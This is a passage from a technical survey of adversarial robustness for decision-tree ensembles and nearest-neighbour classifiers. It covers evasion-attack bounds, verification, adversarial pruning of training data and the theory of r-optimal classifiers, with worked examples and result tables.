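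In the example with three trees on three features, whether the attack succeeds depends on where it starts. If it starts with all three trees voting "fraudulent", the nearest such point has an ℓ1 distance of 0.4. Giving up the second tree's vote reduces the distance most, so the attack moves to (0.5, 0.5, 0.6) and stops at the correct distance of 0.2. If it starts with only the votes of the first and second trees, the distance is 0.3. Giving up either vote restores the original label, and adding the third increases the distance. The attack therefore stops at 0.3, because the better tuple differs in two trees.

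To reduce this risk, Zhang and colleagues use 20 random starting points. When the search stops, they also make random changes and continue if one of them leads to a closer adversarial example.

They attacked boosted models from Chen and colleagues' experiments, so their results give upper bounds on the radius and Chen and colleagues' results give lower bounds. The table shows each method's average ℓ∞ distance divided by the exact average from the same paper. Times are per example, and the exact times come from Chen and colleagues.

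| Dataset | Exact: time | Lower bound ÷ exact | Lower bound: time | Leaf-tuple attack ÷ exact | Leaf-tuple attack: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer | 0.012 s | 0.99 | 0.001 s | 1.06 | 0.001 s |
| Diabetes | 0.061 s | 0.86 | 0.018 s | 1.05 | 0.002 s |
| MNIST, 2 and 6 | 23.0 s | 0.81 | 0.585 s | 1.49 | 0.222 s |
| Ijcnn | 4.64 s | 0.87 | 0.101 s | 1.06 | 0.007 s |
| MNIST | 367 s | 1.00 | 5.14 s | 2.07 | 0.237 s |
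| Fashion-MNIST | 1,150 s | 0.86 | 11.8 s | 2.15 | 0.370 s |
| Webspam | 47.2 s | 0.66 | 0.404 s | 1.25 | 0.051 s |
| Covtype | 355 s | 0.79 | 3.39 s | 1.14 | 0.038 s |
| HIGGS | 68 min | 0.79 | 1.29 s | 1.00 | 0.036 s |

Which method is tighter depends on the dataset. On MNIST, the lower bound is almost exact while the attack overestimates the radius by a factor of two, but on HIGGS the attack is more accurate. The ratios for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, Covtype and HIGGS are approximate because the exact averages come from only 50 examples and the bounds from 500.

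Other attacks overestimated the radius by much more. On MNIST, HopSkipJump's average distance was more than eight times the exact distance. Yang and colleagues' approximate region-based attack, which searches only regions that contain training points, gave 0.983, about 70 times the exact value of 0.014. The features run from 0 to 1, so an analyst who relied on that attack would conclude that the model was almost impossible to fool.

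### Attacking thousands of inputs

An evaluation often requires attacking thousands of inputs to the same ensemble. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) found in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* that successful attacks tend to change the same few features. On MNIST and Webspam, fewer than 10% of the features were each changed in more than 5% of the adversarial examples.

One method attacks a few hundred inputs and ranks the features by how often the attacks change them. It then leaves the top-ranked features free to change and fixes the rest at the input's own values. When a tree tests a fixed feature, only one branch is possible, so the method removes the test and the other branch. If age is fixed at 55, for example, a test of whether age is below 50 is always false. The attack then runs on the smaller trees.

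Any adversarial example for the smaller trees also fools the full ensemble. But if the search fails, an adversarial example that changes a frozen feature may still exist. Cascioli and colleagues call this a false negative. They start with 5% of the features and add more, up to 40%, until a statistical test indicates with 90% confidence that the false-negative rate is below 25%. Their mixed version runs the full attack whenever the restricted one fails or runs out of time.

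They tested this on ten datasets, attacking with both the exact integer program and Veritas, a faster approximate search that Devos, Meert and Davis introduced in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020). Veritas uses the graph of Chen and colleagues, but picks compatible leaves one at a time, guided by an estimate of the best sum it can still reach.

| Attack | Model | Speed-up, restricted | Speed-up, mixed |
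|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program | XGBoost | 2.4–6.6× | 1.6–5.5× |
| Integer program | Random forest | 2.7–25.4× | 1.0–7.2× |
| Veritas | XGBoost | 1.6–19.9× | 1.4–3.8× |
| Veritas | Random forest | 2.9–35.9× | 1.0–4.5× |

Part of the restricted version's advantage comes from its shorter time limit, which was one second per input with the integer program and 0.1 seconds with Veritas, compared with one minute for the full attack. Random forests were harder to attack than XGBoost, and the mixed version had to run the full attack on 22% of inputs for random forests, compared with 8% for XGBoost.

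The average false-negative rate was 6.4%, and the highest was 11.8%. The restricted version would therefore overstate adversarial accuracy by several percentage points. The mixed version avoids this error because it finds an adversarial example within the budget whenever the full attack would. But neither version computes the exact robustness radius, because a closer adversarial example may require changing a frozen feature.

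### Ensembles designed for fast verification

All of these methods work on an ensemble that has already been trained. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara and colleagues (2023) instead train large-spread ensembles, which are easy to verify. In these ensembles, any two thresholds for the same feature in different trees are more than 2r apart, where r is the attacker's budget.

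Under this condition, each feature can affect at most one tree. For a feature to affect two trees, each tree would need a threshold on it within r of the input's value. Those thresholds would be at most 2r apart, which the condition rules out. The verifier can therefore compute separately how much perturbation is needed to flip each tree. For a majority vote, it then adds up the smallest of these amounts, as in the example with three trees on three features. Every step takes polynomial time. Under ℓ∞, the quick bound that adds up the largest reachable leaf value in each tree also becomes exact, because the leaves are always compatible.

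The condition restricts what the ensemble can learn. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 1 and r = 0.05. Thresholds in different trees must be more than 0.1 apart, so at most ten trees can use that feature. If r is 0.2, at most three can. This rules out many useful splits, especially when there are few features or the budget is large. Calzavara and colleagues report that their ensembles were more robust than ordinary ones and took seconds to verify, but lost some accuracy on unaltered inputs, which they consider acceptable.

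Large-spread training was designed for low verification time, although Gerlach and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training method had been designed for this. They did not include it in their comparison, so their timings don't show how large-spread forests perform against other robust forests.

### Checking the whole input space

A certificate covers only the region around one input, so a model can be certified on every test example and still behave badly elsewhere. Since only a constant classifier is robust everywhere, work from 2025 and 2026 searches the whole input space for more specific faults.

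Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, search for places where the output changes and then changes back as a single feature increases. Their example is an admissions model that rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. An ordinary cut-off also separates applicants with almost equal grades, but the decision changes only once as the grade increases.

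Chandra and colleagues measure a glitch by dividing the smaller of the two jumps in output by the distance between the outer inputs. Suppose a boosted model's sum is −0.4 for amounts up to 4.5, +0.2 between 4.5 and 4.6, and −0.4 above 4.6. Both jumps are 0.6 and the outer inputs must be slightly more than 0.1 apart, so the glitch's magnitude is just under 6. They prove that detecting glitches is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4. Their tool, Vikriti, uses an integer program based on Kantchelian and colleagues'. It found glitches in almost every model they examined, and in most cases handled models of up to 1,000 trees and depth 8 within about an hour and a half.

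One glitch was in a model they had trained to predict breast cancer. As the average number of concave points on the cell boundaries rose, the predicted risk of malignancy fell sharply and then rose again within a tiny range. Three oncologists confirmed this was an anomaly.

Chandra and colleagues also argue that ordinary robustness checks raise too many false alarms. Chen and colleagues' tool checked one public model near 2,200 test points and found 258 robustness violations. In 35 of them, nearby training points had different labels, so one would expect the prediction to change. In 137, the nearby training points all had the same label, and in the other 86 there were too few to tell. By this measure, about a fifth of the violations that could be judged were false alarms. Glitches can be false alarms too, since some that Chandra and colleagues found matched reversals in the training data.

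An ensemble is sensitive to a set of features if two inputs that differ only in those features can receive clearly different outputs. This is a problem when the features should have little or no effect. If they are race or gender, for example, such a pair is evidence of unfair treatment. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier tools could find one such pair but could not measure how common they were. The paper's tool, XCount, estimates how many regions of the input space contain an input that belongs to such a pair.

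The two-test tree divides payments into four regions, by whether the amount is above 7 and whether the frequency is above 6. If frequency is the sensitive feature, both regions with large amounts count as sensitive, because changing the frequency there changes the label. The two regions with small amounts do not, so the count is 2 out of 4.

XCount splits the problem into smaller ones and corrects for regions counted more than once. The result is approximate, with a guaranteed limit on the error at a chosen level of confidence. Naik and colleagues tested it on 3,194 problems from ten datasets, with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, and found it about ten times faster than general-purpose counting tools. The count fell when they regularised the ensembles by penalising complexity during training.

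However, the count gives every region the same weight, regardless of its size or how many real inputs fall in it. Thousands of tiny regions that no customer falls into could therefore give one model a higher count than another that treats a large share of customers inconsistently.

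## Removing training points so that the classes lie apart

A classifier that labels two training points correctly, one positive and one negative, must have a boundary between them. If the points are 0.1 apart, that boundary comes within 0.05 of at least one of them. The only way to get a larger robustness radius is to accept an error on one of the two. In adversarial pruning, Yang and colleagues accept such errors before training by removing as few training points as possible so that all remaining points with different labels are more than 2r apart, where r is the desired robustness radius. They then train any classifier on the remaining points.

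### The algorithm on seven points

The defence has four steps:

1. Choose a radius r and a norm.
2. Build a graph with one vertex per training point. Join two points with an edge if their labels differ and they are at most 2r apart.
3. Find the smallest set of points that contains at least one end of every edge. This set is a minimum vertex cover.
4. Delete the points in the cover and train on the others.

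The first three steps do not depend on the classifier, so a defender can prune the data once and then train nearest neighbours, a tree or a forest on it.

For example, suppose the data have one feature and r = 0.1. The positive points are at 0.05, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90, and the negative points are at 0.60, 0.65 and 0.95. Three pairs of points with opposite labels are at most 2r = 0.2 apart: 0.50 and 0.60, 0.50 and 0.65, and 0.90 and 0.95. Deleting 0.50 breaks up the first two pairs, and deleting either 0.90 or 0.95 breaks up the third. No single point belongs to all three pairs, so at least two of the seven points must be deleted, and there are two ways to choose them.

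| Training data for 1-NN | Boundaries | Smallest radius at a stored point |
|---|---|---|
| All seven points | 0.55, 0.775, 0.925 | 0.025 |
| Without 0.50 and 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Without 0.50 and 0.95 | 0.40, 0.775 | 0.125 |

Both pruned classifiers are more robust than the original, and each mislabels the two points removed from its training set. But the first labels every input above 0.775 negative, while the second labels them all positive.

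### Finding the fewest points to remove

With two classes, every edge joins a positive point to a negative one, so the graph is bipartite and a minimum cover is easy to find. A matching is a set of edges that share no points. Any cover must contain at least one end of each edge in a matching, so it has at least as many points as the largest matching has edges. By König's theorem, the smallest cover of a bipartite graph has exactly that many points. In the example, the edges 0.50–0.60 and 0.90–0.95 form a matching of size two, so deleting one point is not enough.

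To turn a largest matching into a cover, the algorithm starts from every positive point outside the matching. It follows any edge to a negative point, then a matching edge back to a positive point, and repeats these steps until it reaches no new points. The cover consists of the positive points it did not reach and the negative points it did. In the example, the unmatched positives at 0.05 and 0.20 have no edges, so the cover is 0.50 and 0.90. If the algorithm starts from the negative side instead, it goes from 0.65 to 0.50 to 0.60, and the cover is 0.50 and 0.95. The label of every input above 0.775 therefore depends on which side the code starts from, which is an arbitrary choice.

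Yang and colleagues find the matching with the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm. It looks for paths that begin and end at unmatched points and alternate between edges outside and inside the matching. Swapping the two kinds of edge along such a path adds one edge to the matching. The algorithm handles many short paths in each round, which keeps the running time to O(m√n) for n points and m edges. This grows as n^1.5 if the number of edges is proportional to n, and can grow as n^2.5 if every positive point conflicts with every negative one.

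Building the graph also takes time, because a simple program compares every positive point with every negative one. For the 13,007 MNIST images of ones and sevens that Yang and colleagues used, that is about 42 million comparisons. For large datasets, they suggest approximate matching algorithms that run in linear time.

With three or more labels, the largest matching can have fewer edges than the number of points that must be removed. If three points with three different labels are all within 2r of one another, the largest matching has one edge, but two points must be removed. Finding the smallest set to remove is then NP-hard. A greedy algorithm picks any remaining edge, deletes both of its points, and repeats until no edges are left. The edges it picks share no points, so any solution must delete at least one point from each. The greedy algorithm deletes two, so it never deletes more than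 twice the minimum. On the seven points above, it deletes 0.90, 0.95, 0.50 and one of the two neighbours of 0.50. This is more points than necessary, but the remaining points are still far enough apart.

### What the gap guarantees for each classifier

After pruning, 1-NN has a robustness radius of at least r at every surviving training point. This follows from the earlier certificate for 1-NN, which covers any change smaller than (d_miss − d_hit)/2, where d_miss is the distance to the nearest point with another label and d_hit is the distance to the nearest point with the predicted label. A surviving point is its own nearest neighbour, so d_hit is 0. Pruning makes d_miss larger than 2r, so the certificate covers every change of size up to r.

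The guarantee is weaker for new inputs. If an input is at distance t from a surviving point, every surviving point with a different label is more than 2r − t away, so 1-NN gives the input the first point's label with a robustness radius of at least r − t. This is useful where the data are dense, but there is no guarantee where the nearest surviving point is r or more away.

The proof also assumes the same norm for pruning, for limiting the attack and for finding the nearest neighbour. Yang and colleagues prune and attack in ℓ∞, but their exact attack requires neighbours chosen by ℓ2 distance. Suppose r = 0.1 and the two stored points are (0, 0) and (0.21, 0.10), with different labels. They are 0.21 apart in ℓ∞, which is more than 2r, so pruning keeps both. But if an attacker moves an input from (0, 0) to (0.088, 0.088), a change of less than r in ℓ∞, it becomes closer in ℓ2 to the second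 stored point than to the first, and 1-NN changes its label. In general, with d features, these mixed norms guarantee a radius of only 2r/(1 + √d). For the 25 features that Yang and colleagues use for images, this is r/3.

The guarantee does not extend to larger k. If the points at 0.50 and 0.95 are deleted in the earlier example, the positive point at 0.90 remains, but the two other points nearest to it are the negative points at 0.65 and 0.60, so 3-NN labels it negative.

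Trees have no such guarantee either, because a tree can split on a feature in which the gap is small. In the earlier example of 100 payments, the two classes were only 0.2 apart in amount but, except for two payments of each class, 6 apart in frequency. With r = 0.5, pruning removes those four exceptions. The remaining payments are 6 apart in ℓ∞, but either feature now separates the classes perfectly, so a tree can still split on amount.

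Gini impurity does not measure the width of a gap, so the two splits tie. A tree that splits on frequency has a radius of 3 at every payment, while one that splits on amount has a radius of 0.1. Pruning still helped, because without it the tree would always have split on amount. But the defender needs another method, such as robust splitting, to ensure that the tree splits on frequency.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give a similar counterexample for histogram classifiers, which divide the input space into boxes without regard to where the gap between the classes lies.

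### A cap on the adversarial accuracy of any classifier

The matching also limits the adversarial accuracy of every other defence on the same data. If two differently labelled points are at most 2r apart, an attacker can move both to the same input. A classifier gives this input only one label, so it must fail on at least one of the two points. The matching in the seven-point example has two edges, which share no points, so every classifier fails on at least two points and has an adversarial accuracy of at most 5/7 at r = 0.1. Vos and Verwer prove the general bound for two classes in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*.

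The cap is exact on the sample, since 1-NN trained on the five remaining points is correct and robust at all five. With more classes, a matching still gives a valid cap, but not always the lowest one.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) extends the bound from finite samples to whole distributions. It pairs all the probability in one class with all the probability in the other. Let C be the smallest possible share of pairs whose two inputs an attacker cannot make identical. If the classes are equally common, the smallest error any classifier can have under attack is (1 − C)/2. For example, if the attacker can make the inputs identical in at most 30% of pairs, C is 0.7 and every classifier fails on at least 15% of inputs. For finite data, this is essentially the matching result.

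They computed the bound for ℓ2 attacks on classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with 2,000 training images per class. Adversarially trained neural networks had a higher error than the bound, and the difference grew with the budget, especially on CIFAR-10. The training did not converge for budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

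Part of the difference may arise because a finite sample has fewer conflicts than the distribution behind it, so on average the bound overstates what a classifier can achieve on new data. This matters most when there are few images and many pixels. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference a better training method could remove.

### Choosing r and paying for it in accuracy

The cap helps with choosing r. Vos and Verwer note that earlier experiments on robust trees used arbitrary attack budgets. An attacker with too small a budget has no effect on the problem, while too large a budget means that no classifier can beat a constant one. They found both problems at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, which left the cap unchanged for the cylinder-bands dataset but lowered it to the share of the larger class for blood-transfusion. They therefore compute the cap over a range of budgets and pick the three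 at which it is a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along its range. In some cases, optimal trees of depth 1 or 2 reached the cap on the training data, so a more complex classifier could not have done better there.

Yang and colleagues tried three settings of r on nine datasets, with features scaled from 0 to 1. In their tables, r appears to be the whole gap between classes, not half of it. If the gap were 2r, then at r = 0.5 it would be 1, the full range of every feature, so every pair of differently labelled points would conflict and only one class could remain. But 8,139 of the 12,000 images of dresses and sandals remained, more than the 6,000 in either class. The table below therefore lists gaps, and the attack budget is half of each gap. The share of points left is also the upper limit on adversarial accuracy for the training data at that budget.

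| Dataset | Left, gap 0.1 | Left, gap 0.3 | Left, gap 0.5 | 1-NN accuracy, unpruned | 1-NN accuracy, gap 0.3 | 1-NN accuracy, gap 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 98.8% | 93.5% | 87.1% | 80.5% | 82.0% | 82.5% |
| Breast-cancer | 100% | 97.9% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 96.5% |
| Covtype | 95.2% | 70.9% | 69.2% | 72.5% | 68.5% | 67.5% |
| Diabetes | 94.2% | 66.7% | 65.1% | 69.5% | 66.0% | 66.0% |
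| T-shirts and shirts | 95.9% | 61.2% | 50.0% | 80.0% | 76.5% | 49.5% |
| Dresses and sandals | 100% | 87.3% | 67.8% | 100% | 98.0% | 94.5% |
| Fourclass | 84.4% | 68.4% | 66.8% | 100% | 75.0% | 56.5% |
| Half-moon | 85.1% | 57.2% | 50.2% | 92.0% | 84.0% | 48.0% |
| MNIST, 1 and 7 | 100% | 85.6% | 52.1% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 81.0% |

They chose the gap of 0.3 for all datasets as a balance between robustness and accuracy. The balance is very different from one dataset to the next. On the Australian and breast-cancer data, pruning removes few points and costs no accuracy. (The small increases are within the noise for 200 test examples.)

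On Fourclass, pruning removes almost a third of the points, and accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. The unpruned classifier made no errors on that test set, so most of the deleted points were very likely correctly labelled points near the other class rather than noise. UCSD ML describes the deleted points as the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, because a classifier can be right and robust on the remaining points but may misclassify the deleted ones.

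### Small classes

At the largest gap, pruning left exactly 6,000 of the 12,000 images of T-shirts and shirts, which is the size of one class. This can happen on any dataset. Deleting the smaller class always removes every edge, so the minimum cover never has more points than that class. Once r is large enough, pruning deletes the entire class, and the classifier trained on the rest predicts the same label for every input.

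When one class is much smaller than the other, the damage from pruning is easy to overlook. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, pruning can delete every fraud and still keep 99% of the data. Pruning can also remove the smaller class from just one area. If a fraudulent payment has two legitimate ones within 2r, and none of the three has other conflicts, pruning deletes the fraud because keeping it would mean deleting both legitimate payments. Pruning removes the point at 0.50 in the seven-point example for the same reason.

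Adversarial pruning, as Yang and colleagues define it, counts all points equally. A defender who cares more about frauds could instead give each of them a larger weight and minimise the total weight removed. With two classes, this can still be solved in polynomial time as a minimum-cut problem.

### Mislabelled and planted points

Pruning often removes labelling errors. A legitimate payment that someone has marked as fraudulent usually lies among other legitimate payments and conflicts with many of them, so deleting it takes fewer deletions than deleting all the points it conflicts with. But if a mislabelled point lies in a sparse area, more than 2r from every point with another label, pruning keeps it, and 1-NN then gives the wrong label to everything within r of it.

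The same reasoning applies when an attacker plants points in the training data. If separating the classes in the clean data takes c deletions, adding k points raises this to at most c + k, because the defender could delete the planted points along with the original c. The defender must still delete at least c genuine points, and the attacker can cause the loss of at most k more.

In the seven-point example, a negative point planted at 0.12 conflicts with the positives at 0.05 and 0.20, and pruning deletes the planted point. Without pruning, it would have changed the 1-NN label of every input between 0.085 and 0.16. The attacker has to plant three points to guarantee that pruning deletes the two genuine ones.

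This bound limits how many points pruning removes but not which ones. If an area contains 50 legitimate and 50 fraudulent payments, all within 2r of one another, pruning has to delete one of the two groups, and nothing determines which. If an attacker plants one more fraudulent payment, pruning still deletes 50 points, but they are now the legitimate ones, so the whole area is classified as fraudulent.

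### Keeping the points with confident labels

Wang and colleagues (2018) had already considered keeping the largest subset of training points in which the classes are far apart, but rejected it because the subset is unstable even with a lot of data. The seven-point example has the same problem, since another negative point at 0.97 would mean deleting the point at 0.90, while another positive point at 0.88 would mean deleting the point at 0.95.

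Their defence for 1-NN therefore first decides which points must stay:

1. For each training point, average the labels (0 or 1) of its k nearest training points, where k = 3 log(2n/δ)/Δ². If the average is within Δ of 1/2, the point has no confident label. Otherwise its confident label is that of the majority.
2. Mark a point if its own label equals its confident label, and all training points within the required gap have that same confident label.
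3. Keep the largest subset that contains every marked point and leaves the classes separated by the gap. (Their r is the whole gap, which is 2r here.)

A marked point can conflict only with points whose labels disagree with their surroundings, so the method keeps the marked point and removes the other. In the mixed area with 50 payments of each kind, no point has a confident label if its k nearest neighbours are as evenly mixed, so the method can still delete either group.

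In their experiments, they set Δ = 0.45 and δ = 0.1. With 2,000 training points, k is about 157, and a label counts as confident only if at least 150 of those neighbours agree. Few points meet this standard where the classes overlap, and when none do, the method is the same as adversarial pruning. This may be why Yang and colleagues measured identical defence scores for the two methods on four of their nine datasets.

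Against white-box attacks, the defence did better than ordinary 1-NN and 1-NN with adversarial training at every attack size on the half-moon and abalone datasets. Half-moon has 2,000 points with two features, and abalone has seven measurements of each of 500 shellfish, from which the classifier predicts age. On 2,000 images of ones and sevens with 784 pixels each, the defence was slightly less accurate against small changes and more accurate against large ones. This difference fits the r − t bound above, since test images in 784 dimensions tend to be far from any stored image.

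With unlimited data, Wang and colleagues' method becomes robust where the most accurate classifier is robust, while adversarial pruning approximates the classifier with the highest astuteness.

Deleting training points to help nearest neighbours is much older than either method, but the early versions kept almost the opposite points. In 1968, Hart proposed making the classifier faster by storing only a small subset that still labels every training point correctly. His method adds a point to the subset whenever the current subset mislabels it. In 1972, Gates added a second pass to drop unnecessary points from the subset. If the procedure goes through the seven points with the positives first, it keeps 0.50, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95 and drops the other three. Points well inside a class are redundant for this purpose, unlike those near the boundary. The smallest radius at a stored point is still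 0.025. Later researchers did prune to force a gap between classes, but they did so to prove bounds on the ordinary error of 1-NN, without an attacker.

### Distances, and how far apart real classes are

Whether two classes are far apart depends on the norm and on how the features represent the data. In the extreme case of binary features under ℓ∞, any two different inputs are exactly 1 apart. If the required gap is below 1, pruning removes only identical inputs with different labels. If it is 1 or more, every positive point conflicts with every negative one, and pruning removes the whole smaller class.

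Yang and colleagues therefore first apply principal component analysis (PCA) to their image datasets, which replaces the features with a smaller number of weighted sums, and then prune in the new space. They do this partly because nearest neighbours and trees usually work on data with few features.

But PCA can alter the size of a change, so a budget in the new space is not equivalent to the same budget on the original features. Under ℓ2, PCA never increases the size of a change, so a guarantee in the new space also holds for the original features, as long as the components are not rescaled afterwards. Under ℓ∞, PCA can make a change much larger. With 784 pixels, changing each pixel by 0.01 can move a single component by up to 0.28.

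In many image datasets, the classes are already far enough apart in the original pixels. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distance between differently labelled images in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet. Apart from a handful of noisy examples, the separation was three to seven times the typical attack budgets, both among training images and between test and training images. Adversarial pruning at those budgets would delete almost nothing, so overlapping classes cannot explain why classifiers trained on these images are easy to fool. This may not hold after PCA. In the 25-feature version of MNIST, creating a gap of 0.3 required deleting 14% of the ones and sevens.

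Results for tabular data are more mixed. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) used the pruning algorithm to measure how many points must be removed from each of 13 datasets to make it r-separated. Eight datasets needed no removals. The other five needed 3%, 12%, 17%, 21% and 32% of their points removed, mostly because their features had been converted to binary values, which can make quite different cases look the same.

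However, the study required an r of only 0.00001. Such a small gap rules out little more than identical inputs with different labels, so a dataset can pass this test and still need many points removed at a realistic budget. Yang and colleagues removed 6% of the points from the diabetes data at a gap of 0.1 and a third at 0.3.

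## The most robust classifier that a distribution allows

Adversarial pruning gives the highest adversarial accuracy that any classifier can reach on the training data. But a classifier has to work on new inputs, so it matters more how high astuteness can be on the distribution that the data come from.

### Maximum accuracy with zero astuteness

The Bayes optimal classifier gives each input its most probable label. No classifier is more accurate, but this rule does not account for how close an input is to others with a different label.

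In an example by Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri from 2020, this leaves it with an astuteness of zero. Inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the probability of a positive label rises and falls quickly:

p(y = +1 | x) = 1/2 + (1/2) sin(4πx/r).

(The paper omits the factor of 1/2 before the sine, which would produce probabilities below 0 and above 1.)

With r = 0.1, each full wave is 0.05 wide, so the most probable label changes every 0.025. The Bayes optimal classifier is right about 82% of the time. But every input is within 0.025 of a change of label, so an attacker who can move inputs by up to 0.1 can always flip the prediction, and the classifier's astuteness at r = 0.1 is 0. A classifier that always outputs "positive" is right half the time and no attack can change its output, so its astuteness is 1/2.

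The 2018 defence by Wang and colleagues keeps training points with confident labels and aims to be robust where the Bayes optimal classifier is robust. On this distribution, the Bayes optimal classifier is not robust anywhere, so achieving that aim would not guarantee any robustness.

### The r-optimal classifier

Yang and colleagues therefore define a different ideal. For a classifier f, let Sⱼ(f, r) be the set of inputs that f labels j with a robustness radius of at least r. Their lemma rewrites astuteness in terms of these sets:

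ast(f, r) = Σⱼ ∫ p(y = j | x) dμ(x), with each integral over Sⱼ(f, r),

where μ is the distribution of inputs. An input counts towards astuteness only if its radius is at least r, which means that it belongs to one of the sets. If it belongs to Sⱼ, the classifier outputs j, and this is correct with probability p(y = j | x). Adding up these probabilities over all inputs gives the formula.

The sets must also lie at least 2r apart. If an input in S₁ and an input in S₂ were closer than that, the point halfway between them would be less than r from both, and would need both labels. The best possible astuteness is therefore the solution to a problem about sets:

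maximise Σⱼ ∫ p(y = j | x) dμ(x) over Sⱼ, subject to d(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) ≥ 2r for all i ≠ j.

The r-optimal classifier is any classifier that outputs j at every input less than r from the best set Sⱼ*. (Yang and colleagues include inputs at exactly r, which could give a midpoint two labels. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri avoid this by requiring the sets to be more than 2r apart.)

Suppose payments come in only three amounts:

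| Amount | Share of all payments | Fraudulent share at this amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 40% | 10% |
| 9 | 40% | 90% |

The Bayes optimal classifier labels payments of 2, 3 and 9 as fraudulent, legitimate and fraudulent respectively, with an accuracy of 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 88%. If r = 1.5, differently labelled sets must be at least 3 apart, so 2 and 3 cannot be in different sets. Putting both in the legitimate set captures 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40 of the probability, while putting both in the fraudulent set captures only 0.20. Payments of 9 are far enough away to be labelled fraudulent, which adds 0.36. The highest possible astuteness is therefore 76%, and the r-optimal classifier labels payments of 2 legitimate although most of them are fraudulent.

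The proof that this classifier maximises astuteness has two steps. First, the sets Sⱼ(f, r) of any classifier f satisfy the distance constraint, so by the lemma no classifier's astuteness exceeds the maximum of the problem. Second, the r-optimal classifier reaches this maximum, because it gives the label j to every point within distance r of an input in Sⱼ*, so each such input has a radius of at least r. This step only needs the classifier's robust sets to contain the best sets. Yang and colleagues claim that the two are equal, but the robust sets can be larger.

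At r = 0, the sets only have to be disjoint, so each input can be given its most probable label, which yields the Bayes optimal classifier. For larger r, the label of one input affects which labels its neighbours can have, so the optimum cannot be built one input at a time. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) points out that the existence of an optimum therefore needs a separate proof, and gives conditions that guarantee one. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that an optimum exists for two equally common classes, under conditions that the usual attack budgets satisfy.

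A distribution can have more than one r-optimal classifier. In the oscillating example, a classifier robust on inputs of both labels must leave a gap at least 0.2 wide. The gap lowers astuteness by about 0.1, and placing its edges well recovers less than 0.02. The constant classifiers "always positive" and "always negative" are therefore both r-optimal, although they disagree on every input.

Optima can also differ in accuracy. Suppose r = 1, half of all payments are legitimate with an amount of 0, and the other half are fraudulent with an amount of 1.5. Labelling everything legitimate gives an astuteness of 1/2. Placing the boundary at 1 gives the same astuteness but labels every unaltered payment correctly. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives further examples and suggests that choosing carefully among the optima could reduce the accuracy lost to robustness.

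### Pruning as the same problem on a sample

In practice, nobody knows μ or p(y = j | x). If we assume that each of the n training points has probability 1/n, the integrals become counts. The problem is then to keep as many training points as possible while ensuring that any two with different labels are at least 2r apart, which is what adversarial pruning does. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, reached the same kind of matching problem by starting from optimal transport rather than a defence.

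With three or more classes, pruning finds the best solution only among classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) shows that a randomised classifier can do better. This is the case, for example, when three equally likely points have different labels and an attacker can make any two of them identical but not all three. Under ℓ2 with r = 1, three points that form a triangle with sides of 1.9 meet this condition.

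A deterministic classifier can be robustly correct on only one of the three points, so its error under attack is 2/3. A randomised classifier can toss a coin to choose between the two possible labels wherever an attack could move two of the points to the same place. It is right at least half the time on every point, so its error is 1/2. Randomising does not help when there are only two classes, and Dai and colleagues expect it to make little difference at the small attack budgets common in practice.

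Yang and colleagues argue that the pruned subsets will approximate the best sets if the training data represent the distribution well. They "posit" that a classifier trained on those subsets will approximate the r-optimal classifier. The resemblance between the two problems does not imply either claim.

A sample can be too sparse to show the conflicts. If the training points in the oscillating example are at 0.1, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.85, pruning with r = 0.1 keeps all four whatever their labels. This suggests an astuteness of 1, although the distribution allows only 1/2. Also, as in the earlier example of 100 payments, a tree trained on pruned data can still place a threshold very close to a training point.

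Dai and colleagues report that the best certifiably robust neural networks had an error of 0.27 on MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 1.52, and 0.6 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1.0. The optimal error on the training images was 0 in both cases, so they conclude that training methods have much room for improvement. The same caution applies to this conclusion, because new images could lie between the training images and raise the optimal error.

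### One radius for all inputs

A small change in r can greatly change the r-optimal classifier. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the probability of a positive label at x is x itself. The Bayes optimal classifier changes label at 1/2 and has an accuracy of 75%. Its astuteness is 3/4 − r − r² for r up to 1/2, and no classifier does better while r is below about 0.207. Above that, a constant classifier has the highest astuteness, 1/2. Raising r from 0.20 to 0.21 therefore changes the r-optimal classifier's label for half of all inputs and lowers its accuracy from 75% to 50%.

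Chowdhury and Urner (2021) show in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* that the r-optimal classifier is at most ε less accurate than the Bayes optimal classifier if at most a share ε of inputs lie within r of a change in the Bayes optimal label. They also show that a slightly larger radius can make the two classifiers disagree on half of all inputs, even when every label is certain.

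Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far the best astuteness falls below the Bayes optimal accuracy. In the example above, this cost is r + r² for small r. In general, it depends on two properties of the distribution:

- The smoothness β limits how sharply label probabilities change. For β up to 1, two inputs at distance t differ in probability by at most a constant times t^β.
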